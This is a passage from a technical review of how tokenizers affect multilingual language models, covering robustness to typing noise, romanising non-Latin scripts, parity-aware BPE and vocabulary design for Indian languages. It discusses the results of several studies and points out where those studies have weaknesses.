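The two key errors caused relative accuracy drops of 0.08 and 0.11, about half or less of the drop TokSuite found for noise in languages other than English. The alterations were probably lighter than TokSuite's, and the models were mostly larger and had far more training. Still, all eleven models lost accuracy on both key errors, including the three that reason before answering.

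Errors that produced a wrong but intact word did almost no harm, while those that turned a word into a jumble did. This is consistent with fragmentation being harmful, but a jumbled word also gives any reader less information about what was meant. The homophone errors came from a fixed list of words, and many questions may have contained none of them, so their effect could be larger than the table shows. Mibayashi and Ohshima did not measure how the errors changed the tokens and leave that to future work.

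Full-width letters are wide Latin letters that fit the spacing of Japanese characters. Writing English questions in them caused an average drop of 0.57 in TokSuite, but they made no difference in the Japanese study's questions. The Japanese study changed much less of each question, and its models had probably seen many full-width letters in training, because Japanese writers use them routinely.

### Consistency as an explanation

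Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster did well because it tokenizes the same word more consistently. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" at the start of a text and another for "hello" after a space. Gemma-2's has four, counting capitalised versions, and the model has to learn that they all mean the same thing. TokenMonster unifies such variants. It also looks ahead in the text before splitting it, instead of applying merges in a fixed order. ByT5 is consistent in another way, since a typing error changes only one or two bytes.

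The researchers present this as speculation, but several of their results support it. When the English questions were in capitals, TokenMonster had a drop of −0.03, against an average of 0.14. The clearest case is XGLM, whose tokenizer first converts decorative characters, such as circled or double-struck letters, into plain ones. On questions in such characters its drop was 0.11, while the other thirteen tokenizers had drops between 0.51 and 0.61. The conversion gives the model almost the same tokens as the plain question, and most of the loss disappears. However, it also leaves XGLM's tokenizer unable to represent the decorative characters.

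Something similar may explain the Turkish keyboard result. TokenMonster splits an accented letter into a plain letter and a mark, so typing "s" for "ş" changes less of the input. But TokenMonster had no such advantage for Italian typed on an English keyboard, where its drop was 0.21 and the average was 0.18.

Consistency also can't explain the Persian results. TokenMonster uses 7.74 tokens per Persian word and ByT5 uses 7.72, so both split Persian almost byte by byte and should be about equally consistent. Yet typing on an Arabic keyboard caused a performance drop of 0.25 for TokenMonster and 0.39 for ByT5.

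Training can also make a model more robust to inconsistent tokens. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) trained a very small model on text split into tokens in varying ways, and tested it on the TokSuite questions. When the test text was also split irregularly, the model's accuracy was 0.354, compared with 0.297 for a model trained on standard splits. When the test text was split normally, it was slightly less accurate, at 0.362 against 0.375. Among particular alterations to the text, accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.41 on neighbouring-key errors but fell from 0.59 to 0.41 on contractions.

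### A small drop from a low start

TokenMonster's model lost less accuracy than the others on the altered questions, but it didn't answer more of them correctly. It answered 76 percent of the unaltered questions correctly, the lowest of the fourteen, while Qwen-3's model answered 88 percent. A rough calculation that applies each model's average drop to its accuracy on the unaltered questions gives about 63 percent for TokenMonster and 65 percent for Qwen-3, with all fourteen between 62 and 67 percent.

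Another experiment in the paper shows that a model can have a smaller average drop in accuracy and still answer fewer altered questions correctly. Altıntaş and colleagues converted a trained model's token probabilities into probabilities for single bytes, which removes some effects of where the tokenizer cuts the text. With Gemma-2's tokenizer, this reduced the average drop from 0.26 to 0.17, as good as TokenMonster's. But it also lowered accuracy on unaltered questions from 86 to 65 percent, so the model answered only about 54 percent of the altered questions correctly, down from 64 percent.

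### What more training does

The researchers also trained the Llama-3.2 version in three sizes. Models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, although their accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 78 to 93 percent. For noise outside English, the largest model's drop was 0.14, compared with 0.24 for the 1-billion-parameter model. The difference was smaller for keyboards and romanisation, where the drops were 0.30 and 0.34.

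From this, and from tests of larger public models, Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than size, training time or data. But their own figures for public models point to a large effect of training. Two comparisons are fairly close, because the tokenizer is the same and so is the accuracy on unaltered questions:

| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Drop, keyboards and romanisation | Drop, all alterations |
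|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite model with Gemma-2's tokenizer | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Google's Gemma-2-2b | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| TokSuite model with Qwen-3's tokenizer | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Google trained Gemma-2-2b on 2 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as the TokSuite models received. Its drop is 0.09 smaller than that of the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer, a difference as large as the one between that TokSuite model and the TokenMonster one. The tokenizer can't explain the smaller drop, since both models use the same one. More training text could explain it, but the public models also differ in design and in the mix of their training text, and Qwen3-8B is several times larger.

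### Scarce romanised text

Scarce romanised training text may account for much of the loss on Pinyin and Persian in Latin letters. Every tokenizer lost at least 0.40 on both, and the differences between tokenizers were smaller than the loss they all shared. The developers had filtered the Chinese and Persian training text for quality, and Pinyin is rare in such data. All fourteen models shared this shortage, as did the three sizes of the Llama-3.2 version, which would explain why a larger model hardly helped. In the Sarvam-M results on romanised mathematics, most of the script gap disappeared with the tokenizer unchanged, which is consistent with this explanation.

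The small differences between tokenizers are only limited evidence that the choice of tokenizer matters little, because most of the models are close to guessing and a better tokenizer has little room to show an advantage. The models in the triage study had seen much more text and had far smaller script gaps, so a difference between tokenizers might be easier to detect among them.

TokSuite also can't show which feature of a tokenizer matters, because its fourteen tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, training text, word rules and treatment of capitals all at once. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) addressed this by training 52 tokenizers that varied these choices systematically, and added two existing ones. With each tokenizer, they trained a model of about 1.3 billion parameters on text in 31 languages.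 In every language, changing the tokenizer altered bits per byte more than changing the random seed did. The effect tended to be larger for languages with a smaller share of the training text (rank correlation −0.52). No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one.

If romanised text behaves like a language with little training data, the tokenizer may matter more for it than TokSuite's scores suggest. Researchers could test this by retraining the fourteen models with some romanised Chinese and Persian in the training data. If scarcity is the main cause, all fourteen should improve by a similar amount. If how a tokenizer splits romanised words also matters, the models' scores should differ more once they are well above chance.

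## Converting text to Latin letters on purpose

Developers can also romanise text deliberately when a tokenizer fragments its native script. This improved models in several experiments, but the models in the triage study were less accurate on romanised messages. Training seems to be the main difference, since the models in the successful experiments learned from romanised text in the same spelling scheme used to test them.

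### Llama 2 and five Indian languages

Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024), in *ROMANSETU*, adapted Llama 2, a mainly English model, to Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Malayalam. They trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter version on native script and another on Latin letters, in three steps:

1. They collected about 500 million words of web text per language. For the romanised copy, they converted this text with IndicXlit, software that has learned from examples how people informally spell Indian languages in Latin letters.
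2. They continued training each copy on its version of the text, mixed with English so that it would not forget English. They left the vocabulary unchanged.
3. They fine-tuned each copy on 120,000 instructions with answers per language, most of them machine-translated from English.

The table shows tokens per word and the quality of translations from English. The chrF score works like chrF++ but compares only character sequences. Husain and colleagues converted the romanised copy's translations back to native script before scoring them.

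| Language | Tokens per word, native | Tokens per word, romanised | chrF, native copy | chrF, romanised copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 18.44 | 3.39 | 23.9 | 26.0 |
| Hindi | 7.36 | 2.98 | 44.1 | 49.1 |
| Malayalam | 12.85 | 5.04 | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| Marathi | 8.91 | 3.64 | 40.3 | 44.8 |
| Tamil | 12.11 | 4.89 | 39.3 | 41.5 |

Romanising reduced tokens per word by a factor of about 2.5 in four languages and more than 5 in Gujarati. Translation improved in all five, by 3.4 points on average, but larger reductions in tokens did not bring larger improvements. Gujarati had the largest reduction and the smallest improvement.

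Converting the output back to native script introduces errors, so these scores may understate the benefit. When the researchers scored both copies' output in Latin letters, the average difference was 6.7 points, although this scoring can't detect cases where the model confuses words that romanisation makes identical. The paper's summary gives a larger gain of about 8 points in native script, based on a score of 46.87 for the romanised copy. However, that copy's scores by language average 40.8, and 46.87 matches the native copy's average in Latin letters, so the number probably comes from the wrong column.

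Results on other tasks were mixed. These are averages over the five languages for the fine-tuned copies:

| Task | Measure | Native | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into English | chrF | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| Summarising news | ROUGE-L | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| Writing headlines | ROUGE-L | 12.6 | 16.0 |
| Choosing a cause or effect | F1 | 37.3 | 45.5 |
| Judging sentiment | F1 | 88.9 | 82.4 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | F1 | 42.3 | 38.4 |
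| Yes-or-no questions | accuracy | 60.0 | 47.0 |
| General knowledge, four options | accuracy | 24.6 | 26.3 |

The romanised copy did better at writing, as measured by ROUGE-L (overlap with a reference text), but worse on three of the tasks that require choosing an answer. On general knowledge, both copies scored close to chance. Before instruction fine-tuning, the romanised copy led on sentiment by 92.8 to 87.3 with three examples in the prompt, so the fine-tuning may have caused it to fall behind.

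### Training from scratch in either script

Llama 2 had seen very little text in the native scripts, which gave romanisation an advantage. Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, compared the two more fairly by training models from scratch, each with a tokenizer built for its script. The models have 149 million parameters and analyse text instead of generating it. For each of six languages, the researchers trained one model on native text and two on romanised versions of the same documents, with the same amount of computation.

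One romanised version came from URoman, a program that converts almost any script into Latin letters without accents. The other came from UConv, which follows standard schemes that use accents and so preserves more distinctions. The table shows average scores on five tasks, including finding names, sorting texts by topic and recognising what a user wants.

| Language | Native | URoman | UConv |
|---|---|---|---|
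| Arabic | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Russian | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Vietnamese | 82.0 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| Chinese | 78.4 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Japanese | 74.9 | 71.7 | 73.6 |
| Average | 79.7 | 78.4 | 79.2 |

The average loss was 1.3 points with URoman and 0.5 with UConv, and nearly all of it came from Chinese and Japanese. Vietnamese already uses Latin letters, and its score hardly changed even though URoman removes its tone marks.

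Romanising also saved far fewer tokens in this experiment. URoman reduced the token count by 7.0 percent for Arabic and 5.7 percent for Vietnamese, whereas romanising the Indian languages reduced it by 60 to 80 percent with Llama 2. Llama 2's tokenizer had few merges for the native scripts, unlike the native-script tokenizers used here.

### Fewer tokens and fewer distinctions

Converting a script with thousands of characters into a few dozen letters makes the same letter sequences recur more often, so a tokenizer can cover more text with the same number of merges. But different words can end up with the same spelling, and the model then has to use context to distinguish them.

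The Chinese sentence 人人生而自由平等 ("All human beings are born free and equal") contains 生, "to be born". URoman gives it the same spelling as many other characters, including these two:

| Character | Meaning | UConv | URoman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 生 | to be born | shēng | sheng |
| 声 | sound | shēng | sheng |
| 省 | province | shěng | sheng |

UConv's tone marks separate "province" from the others, but "to be born" and "sound" have the same tone and remain identical. Ebing and colleagues measure this loss as token collapse:

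$$\text{token collapse} = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct tokens after romanising}}{\text{distinct tokens before romanising}}$$

If a text contained only these three characters, each a single token, the collapse would be 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 with URoman and 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33 with UConv. In the real vocabularies, Chinese and Japanese had much more collapse and saved more tokens when the vocabulary was small. Arabic, Hindi and Russian changed little with vocabulary size.

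Romanisation lowered scores more on tasks that provided less context. In Chinese, URoman lowered the score for finding names from 75.4 to 68.1, and UConv lowered it to 71.4. The texts in this task are often very short, which leaves little context for telling apart different characters romanised as "sheng". On judging whether one sentence follows from another, UConv scored 74.7, compared with 74.8 for native script.

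Some of the Japanese loss may come from the programs rather than from romanisation itself. Both programs gave 人 ("person") its Chinese reading, "ren", in a Japanese sentence where it is pronounced "hito". The documentation for translit, another romanisation program, describes the same fault. Translit turns 東京タワー ("Tokyo Tower") into "dong jing tawa-", so a model can't connect the name with "Tokyo" in English text.

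### Help for languages the model has not seen

Romanisation can also help a model apply what it learned in one language to another, because related words look more alike in a common script. In *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 16 small models from scratch on four groups of eight languages, using four kinds of input: native script, romanised text, phonetic symbols and a cipher. The cipher shifts each romanised letter along the alphabet by a different number of places for each language, so that "apple" becomes "ettpi" with a shift of four. It keeps the Latin letters but removes most of the resemblance between related words.

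In the first version of the paper, romanised text did best in 7 of 8 combinations of task and language group. The current version adds a third task, labelling parts of speech, and romanised text does best in 11 of 12 combinations. The cipher did best in the remaining one. Nearly all the benefit was in languages missing from the models' original training.

For finding names in unseen languages, the average score over the four groups was 67.5 in native script, 71.6 with the cipher and 73.8 with romanised text, so familiar letters alone provided about two thirds of the improvement. The tokenizers in this experiment replaced unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" marker, which any conversion to Latin letters avoids. A model with byte fallback would probably gain less.

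Fewer tokens per word explained little of the improvement. Across all input types, the rank correlation between tokens per word (fertility) and score was −0.16, and within romanised text it was indistinguishable from zero. The share of the vocabulary that a language used was a better predictor, at 0.42.

Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, trained text-generating models from scratch on English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam, either in native scripts or in Latin letters produced by URoman. They also fine-tuned the native-script models on romanised examples of each task, as a developer might do to avoid training a new model. The table shows F1 scores for the largest models, which have about a billion parameters. The unseen languages are Arabic, Bengali, Greek and French.

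| Original training | Fine-tuning | User's intent, seen languages | User's intent, unseen | Sentence inference, seen | Sentence inference, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| native | native | 82.9 | 61.4 | 79.7 | 68.1 |
| romanised | romanised | 84.9 | 70.4 | 81.6 | 74.5 |
| native | romanised | 64.0 | 57.5 | 70.4 | 69.3 |

Romanising from the start gave the best results, especially in unseen languages. Romanising only at the fine-tuning stage gave much worse results in languages the model already knew. On the intent task, the Hindi score fell from 84.7 to 57.1. The English score also fell, from 84.0 to 79.1, although URoman leaves English text unchanged, so the change of script can't explain the whole loss.

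Fine-tuning on romanised text helped GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English. The large version's intent score rose from 45.0 to 60.9, and its score for Malayalam more than doubled. Zhang and colleagues conclude that late romanisation helps a model that doesn't know the native script and disrupts one that does. This fits the Llama 2 results, since Llama 2 was also trained mainly on English.

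A fault in the native-script tokenizer may have exaggerated the benefit of romanising from the start. Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam took about three times as many tokens in native script as in Latin letters, although the tokenizer had been trained on all three. Russian and Urdu, also written in non-Latin scripts, showed no such increase. Of these five languages, only the three affected write vowels as combining marks, which suggests that the tokenizer used the letters-only word rule, the default in the Hugging Face software that Zhang and colleagues used. But the rule can't explain all of the benefit, because the romanised model also did better in English and Spanish, which the rule doesn't affect.

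### Prompting a model to speak Tulu

Tulu has more than 2 million speakers on the south-west coast of India but is almost absent from the internet. People often write it in the script of Kannada, a much larger neighbouring language, and models then tend to answer in Kannada. Devadiga and Chopra (2026), in *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, tried to prevent this through the prompt alone, using a romanisation of their own with accents for distinctions that matter in Tulu. They report these results for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

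| Script | Tokens per word | Answers contaminated with Kannada | Correct grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannada script | 3.2 | 88% | 15% |
| Informal romanisation | 1.8 | 48% | 42% |
| Their romanisation | 1.4 | 5% | 85% |

Other parts of the prompt, rather than the script, were probably the main cause of the improvement. The figures of 5 and 85 percent come from a prompt of about 2,800 tokens that also contained grammar tables, examples and a list of 50 Kannada words to avoid. When the prompt only asked for romanised Tulu, 80 percent of the answers still contained Kannada words. Adding the grammar reduced that to 28 percent, and adding the list reduced it to 12.

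The long prompt also adds tokens. At a saving of 1.8 tokens per word, a conversation would need more than 1,500 words of Tulu to offset them. Devadiga and Chopra found that lower token counts were associated with less contamination, but the prompts differed in too many other ways to show that one caused the other.

### Romanised words inside a model

Two studies looked for romanised text inside models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes form a word in Latin letters before writing it in its native script. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally predicts the next token only from the last layer's output. The study used the logit lens, a method that applies this final prediction step to earlier layers to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

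When Llama 2 translated the French "porte" ("door") into Hindi दरवाज़ा (darwaza), romanised pieces such as "w" and "aza" appeared in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari did. The researchers checked the last ten layers of several models for romanised pieces with a probability above 0.1. They found them in six of the seven languages tested, all but Chinese. The pieces were rare at the start of a word, appearing in at most about 1 percent of cases for a given layer, but rose to as much as 20 percent at the word's last token. The researchers did not test whether removing the romanised forms made the output worse, so the models may not depend on them.

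In a second experiment, Saji and colleagues tested whether a model represents a word's meaning the same way in native script and in Latin letters. They ran the model on a prompt to translate one word, such as "elephant", and copied its internal state at that word into a second run, where the prompt was to translate "sun". If the copied state carries the meaning, the model should output "elephant" in the second run. The probability of that output was almost the same at every layer whether the copied word was in native script or Latin letters.

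Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked at the units inside the layers, which become more or less active depending on the text. They measured how often each unit was active in each language and selected those that were active mainly in one. They did this separately for native and romanised versions of the same sentences, then compared the two sets of units, $A$ and $B$:

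$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of 100 units with 40 in common have an overlap of 40/160 = 0.25. The average overlap between native and romanised text was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Shuffling the words in each sentence without changing the script left an overlap of about 0.6. Romanised text shared almost none of these units with English.

The findings are compatible because the methods examine different parts of the model. Verma and colleagues selected only units that respond mainly to one language, which excludes any unit that represents a meaning across all languages. A model could therefore use separate units to recognise "paani" and पानी and still represent both with the same concept of water. The studies disagree more in interpretation. Saji and colleagues describe romanisation as a bridge between meaning and native script, while Verma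 and colleagues found that romanised input occupies its own area. Neither study shows that a model converts native-script input into Latin letters to process its meaning.

### Why the same conversion helps and harms

In the triage study, romanised messages lowered accuracy, and converting them back to native script recovered most of the loss. Those models handled the native scripts well, had no special training on romanised text, and received whatever spellings users typed. By contrast, the romanised copy of Llama 2 was trained on about 500 million romanised words per language, all spelled by one program.

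Consistent spelling is not enough without the training. Verma and colleagues used a program to romanise sentences, so users' spelling habits had no effect, and then had models translate them into English. The table gives BERTScore, which measures how close a translation is in meaning to a reference translation (higher is better).

| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanised | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanised |
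|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

*5-Dialects-BN* (Jawad, Jim et al., 2026) reports a similar loss for Bangla and five of its dialects. Without examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's BLEU score for translation into English fell from 46.4 to 40.1 when the input was romanised, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 38.0 to 24.6. All seven models tested did worse, and the loss remained under three fixed spelling schemes. Jawad and colleagues attribute the loss to both fragmentation and the romanisation's merging of distinct sounds, but the romanised text usually took fewer tokens than the native script. Fine-tuning on 1,000 romanised examples did not close the gap, possibly because that is very little text for learning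 a new way of writing.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that training matters, because they used the same romanisation program throughout. Models trained in Latin letters from the start did well on romanised tasks, while those trained in native scripts did badly even after fine-tuning. Sarvam-M's results on romanised mathematics suggest the same.

One result doesn't fit the explanation that late romanisation only helps models that don't know the script. Husain and colleagues also fine-tuned BLOOM, a multilingual model whose vocabulary covers Indian scripts well, and the romanised version again did better than the native one. These experiments also don't show how much harm inconsistent spelling does by itself, because none of them trained a model on one romanisation scheme and then tested it on messages that people had typed.

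Developers can train a model on both native-script and romanised text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a corpus that includes romanised copies of some of its native-script text in 12 Indian languages. The researchers translated English documents into native script, then used Google's Gemma 4 to romanise the translations. Romanised text generated directly from English contained more invented content and more leftover English. Training on both versions could teach a model to read romanised text without losing the native script, but text romanised by one model probably varies less in spelling than messages written by millions of users.

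## Vocabularies built or rebuilt for many languages

Developers can adapt a model's vocabulary to the languages it will process, instead of romanising text to fit a vocabulary that covers the native script badly. They can build a new tokenizer before training a model, or add or replace tokens in an existing model. Changing an existing model's tokens costs far less than training a new model, but the model then has to learn to use the new tokens.

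### Choosing merges for the worst-served language

Ordinary BPE adds the pair that is most frequent in the whole training text, so the languages with the most text get the most merges. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, proposed a version that picks each merge for the language with the longest token sequences. It uses training text labelled by language and a small set of parallel sentences, and repeats three steps until the vocabulary is full:

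1. It tokenizes the parallel sentences with the merges chosen so far and finds the language that needs the most tokens.
2. It counts neighbouring pairs in that language's training text alone and selects the most frequent one.
3. It applies this merge to the text in every language, since other languages may contain the same pair.

Three invented languages, A, B and C, have training texts of 10,000, 2,400 and 520 tokens. The table shows how often four pairs occur in those texts.

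| Pair | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t + h | 900 | 10 | 0 | 910 |
| e + r | 700 | 60 | 0 | 760 |
| k + a | 20 | 200 | 20 | 240 |
| m + u | 10 | 20 | 60 | 90 |

Ordinary BPE uses only the totals. It joins t + h first and e + r second, and both merges mainly help A.

Parity-aware BPE first compares token counts for the parallel sentences, which take 1,000 tokens in A, 1,200 in B and 1,300 in C. C needs the most, so the first merge is C's most frequent pair, m + u, even though it is the rarest of the four pairs overall. That merge cuts C to 1,150 tokens and B to 1,190. B now needs the most, so the second merge is B's most frequent pair, k + a.

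The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the results are. With $x_i$ for the tokens that language $i$ needs and $n$ for the number of languages, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_i x_i}$$

A value of 0 means that every language needs the same number of tokens.

| Tokens for the parallel sentences | A | B | C | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either merge | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 0.057 |
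| Ordinary BPE, after two merges | 840 | 1,165 | 1,300 | 0.093 |
| Parity-aware BPE, after two merges | 997 | 1,090 | 1,100 | 0.022 |

The two parity-aware merges remove only 330 tokens from the training text, compared with 1,670 for ordinary BPE, because most of that text is in language A. But on the parallel sentences, where each language counts equally, parity-aware BPE needs fewer tokens in total, 3,187 compared with 3,305.

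Foroutan and colleagues trained tokenizers with 128,000 entries on web text in 30 languages, with more text for the larger languages. They also tried three variants. The first limits any language to about 7 of every 100 consecutive merges. The second is a hybrid that uses ordinary BPE for the first half of the merges and the parity-aware rule for the second half. The third needs no parallel sentences because the developer sets a target compression for each language. The table shows results on FLORES sentences that were not used to choose the merges.

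| Tokenizer | Gini coefficient | Tokens per sentence | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 0.064 | 36.4 | 3.99 |
| Parity-aware | 0.007 | 36.2 | 4.08 |
| Parity-aware, limited selection | 0.009 | 36.0 | 4.04 |
| Hybrid | 0.015 | 36.0 | 4.06 |
| Target compression, no parallel text | 0.040 | 37.0 | 4.40 |

The plain parity-aware version reduced the Gini coefficient by 89 percent while leaving the average sentence the same length in tokens. The fertility of about 4 looks high because the languages include Chinese, Japanese and Thai, in which the text between two spaces can be a whole sentence.

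The average is unchanged on FLORES, which gives every language equal weight, like the parallel sentences in the invented example. A provider whose users mostly write English might still process more tokens in total with this method.

Foroutan and colleagues tested whether the fairer vocabulary harms a model by training 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, with either ordinary BPE or the hybrid. On twelve benchmarks in 22 languages, the hybrid scored higher in 14 languages and lower in 6. English rose from 43.0 to 44.2 percent, for example, and Persian fell from 42.8 to 39.2. Most of the differences were smaller than the standard error. The average over the 22 languages was 36.2 percent for the hybrid, 36.0 for ordinary BPE and 31.1 for guessing. With scores this close to guessing, the experiment makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely but could easily miss a small gain or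 loss. It didn't include the plain parity-aware version, which had the lowest Gini coefficient.

Parity-aware BPE can't make up for a faulty rule for splitting text into words. Under GPT-2's rule, the algorithm would run out of useful merges for Nepali. Its limit on consecutive merges keeps it from continuing to select Nepali after that, but the rule would still prevent the Nepali token count from falling below a certain minimum.

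Foroutan and colleagues report no results on romanised text. A developer could treat romanised Hindi as a separate language, with its own training text and a romanised copy of the parallel sentences. Otherwise the algorithm never measures how many tokens romanised Hindi takes, and the tokenizer splits its words using merges chosen for English and other Latin-script languages.

### Merges that span words

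Tokenizers normally don't merge text across spaces, so even an ideal vocabulary needs at least one token per word. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) built a tokenizer without that limit for English, code and 22 Indian languages. They called it IndicSuperTokenizer in November 2025 and have since renamed it MUTANT-Indic.

Rana and colleagues trained their tokenizer in two stages. The first stage used ordinary BPE, with merges only inside words, to fill 180,000 of the 200,000 vocabulary entries. In the second, merges could cross spaces, so frequent phrases such as "wake up" and "in the morning" became single tokens. They still blocked merges across sentence boundaries, because tokens that span two sentences can make a model's output unstable.

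The table gives tokens per word on their own test collection. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, uses a version of GPT-4o's tokenizer.

| Language | GPT-OSS | Llama 4 | MUTANT-Indic, word-internal merges only | MUTANT-Indic, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.36 | 1.23 |
| Nepali | 2.10 | 2.46 | 1.59 | 1.62 |
| Tamil | 3.18 | 5.87 | 2.07 | 2.12 |
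| Odia | 6.26 | 10.51 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Santali | 13.01 | 9.04 | 3.60 | 3.72 |

MUTANT-Indic used the fewest tokens per word of all the tokenizers compared in 20 of the 24 categories (22 Indian languages, English and code). On average, it used 39.5 percent fewer than Llama 4's tokenizer.

Most of the saving in the Indian languages came from the ordinary merges. The phrase merges lowered the token count for English and Hindi but raised it slightly for Nepali, Tamil and Santali, probably because phrases took up entries that could have held more pieces of words. Averaged over all 24 categories, the phrase merges lowered the count only from 1.84 to 1.83 tokens per word. The choice of word rule had a far larger effect. With GPT-2's rule instead of Llama 4's, Nepali took 4.37 tokens per word, close to the count that Regmi and colleagues found.

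Rana and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on about 53 billion tokens each, one with Llama 4's tokenizer and one with MUTANT-Indic. Both models averaged 0.279 on English tests. On tests in Indian languages, the average was 0.388 with Llama 4's tokenizer and 0.394 with MUTANT-Indic. The MUTANT-Indic model must have trained on more text in the same number of tokens, yet its scores were hardly better. Several of the tests were too hard for models of this size. On one test with four options per question, both models scored about 0.26, and guessing would score 0.25.

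They also report that the MUTANT-Indic model produced 169 tokens per second, compared with 118 for the other model, and attribute the difference to better compression. But better compression puts more text into each token, so it should raise the number of words per second, not the number of tokens. The time per token should stay about the same, because the two models have the same size and nearly the same number of vocabulary entries. The fertility figures give a more reliable estimate of the time saved. At equal speed per token, a Hindi reply would take about a third less time than with Llama 4's tokenizer.

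None of the reported tests used romanised text. Rana and colleagues also filtered mixtures of scripts out of the training text and checked that each document was in the expected script, which probably removed most romanised Hindi from the web pages.

### Spelling, algorithm and vocabulary size in 17 languages

Karthika and colleagues trained tokenizers for 17 Indian languages to test how much several other choices matter. They compared BPE with Unigram, which discards candidate pieces instead of merging them, and tested the effect of making spelling more uniform. Hindi writers can spell "inside" as अन्दर or अंदर, with the "n" as a consonant or as a dot above the line, and a tokenizer treats these as different words. A normalisation program changed the dot to the matching consonant throughout the text.

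| Algorithm | Spelling | 32,000 entries | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | as written | 2.190 | 1.926 | 1.717 | 1.568 |
| BPE | normalised | 2.137 | 1.872 | 1.664 | 1.517 |
| Unigram | as written | 2.148 | 1.895 | 1.695 | 1.575 |
| Unigram | normalised | 2.093 | 1.838 | 1.663 | 1.530 |

Vocabulary size made the largest difference, but each doubling saved fewer tokens than the one before. Entries beyond 128,000 seem more arbitrary, because BPE and Unigram agreed on a growing share of their entries up to that size but on a smaller share at 256,000. Inequality between languages also rose, with BPE's Gini coefficient going from 0.034 to 0.042.

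The two algorithms produced almost equal token counts, but Unigram's cuts matched the boundaries between meaningful parts of words more often in all four languages tested for this (Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati and Tamil).

Normalising the spelling saved 2 to 3 percent of the tokens, though the program changed only 4.4 percent of the words in the FLORES test sentences. Romanised text has far more spelling variation, so uniform spelling could save more there. Karthika and colleagues did not test this. They excluded sentences with more than ten Latin-script words from the tokenizer's training text and measured token counts on native-script sentences.

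Karthika and colleagues also built a separate vocabulary for each language family and combined them, so that languages with a lot of text would not crowd out the others. This lowered fertility for 14 of the 17 languages but raised it for Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, and the average barely changed, from 1.663 to 1.658.

They trained small BERT-type models with each vocabulary and fine-tuned them on two tasks in 11 languages. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the average score was 65.7 with the combined vocabulary and 64.4 with the shared one. On finding names, the average was 75.4 with the combined vocabulary and 74.3 with the shared one. Assamese accounts for more than two thirds of the gain on names, and four languages scored lower with the combined vocabulary. Without fine-tuning, the shared vocabulary did better on the sentence task, but this is weak evidence because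 both models scored below the one third expected from guessing.

### Why new tokens need more training

Building a new tokenizer doesn't help the users of an existing model. A model stores a row of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and uses it whenever the token appears in the input. It also uses a row for each token, sometimes the same one, to calculate how likely that token is to come next. A token added after training has no row for either purpose.

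Suppose a model has always received पानी as three pieces and a developer adds it as a single token. The word immediately takes one token instead of three, but the model has not been trained on the new token, and its other weights were trained on the three pieces. The developer therefore chooses starting values for the new token's embeddings and continues training the model on text in the language.

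There are several ways to choose the starting values:

- **Random values** have the same average and spread as the existing rows but contain no information about the word.
- **Averaging** uses the rows of the pieces that the old tokenizer would have produced.
- **FOCUS** uses a weighted average of the rows of existing tokens with similar meanings, which it finds with a separate set of word vectors.

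If the old tokenizer splits a word into pieces $t_1$ to $t_k$ with embeddings $e_{t_1}$ to $e_{t_k}$, averaging gives

$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{t_i}$$

For two pieces with the values (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.0), the new row starts at their average, (0.3, 0.3). Averaging ignores the order of the pieces, so two words built from the same pieces in a different order start with identical values, and only further training separates them.

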